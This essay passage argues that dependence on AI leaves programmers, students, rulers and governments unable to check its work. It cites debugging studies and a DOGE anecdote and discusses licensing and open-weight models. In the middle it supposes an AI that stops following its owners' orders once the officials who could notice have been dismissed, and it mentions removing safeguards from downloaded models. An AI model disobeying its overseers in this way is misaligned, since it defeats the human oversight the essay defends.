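People who cannot do a job without AI usually cannot tell when AI does it badly. Liu describes programmers who now supervise generated code "they barely understand". In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who had used AI fell furthest behind in debugging, a skill anyone supervising such code needs.

The history pupil has the same difficulty when her chatbot changes its answer about the Civil War. The supplier may have ordered the change, or an update may have caused it by accident. If she has never learned to check the answer against other sources, she is vulnerable to both a dishonest supplier and a faulty machine.

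Owners can end up in the same position. A ruler who used AI to seize power and then dismissed the officials it replaced might have nobody left who could tell whether it was still following orders. Concentrating power this way would make an AI that stopped following them more dangerous, because fewer people could notice the problem or take over its work.

Governments may also lose the experts who could check AI's work before AI can replace them. Shortly after Donald Trump's re-election, Farrell or Shalizi asked somebody close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, whether firing many experts would harm national security. The person said it would not matter, because AI would match human abilities in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. Even if that forecast had been right, the government would have needed some of those experts to check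 that AI was doing their work properly.

Controlling dangerous machines can give their owners more power. A government might license only a few AI firms and ban open-weight models, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. This could prevent some disasters, but schools would lose the option of running a tutor that no supplier can change. The government could avoid much of this conflict by restricting only the most capable models, since a history tutor needs far less ability than a system that can attack computer networks. Hospitals and power companies would be harder to exempt, because they might need the models the government wanted to restrict.
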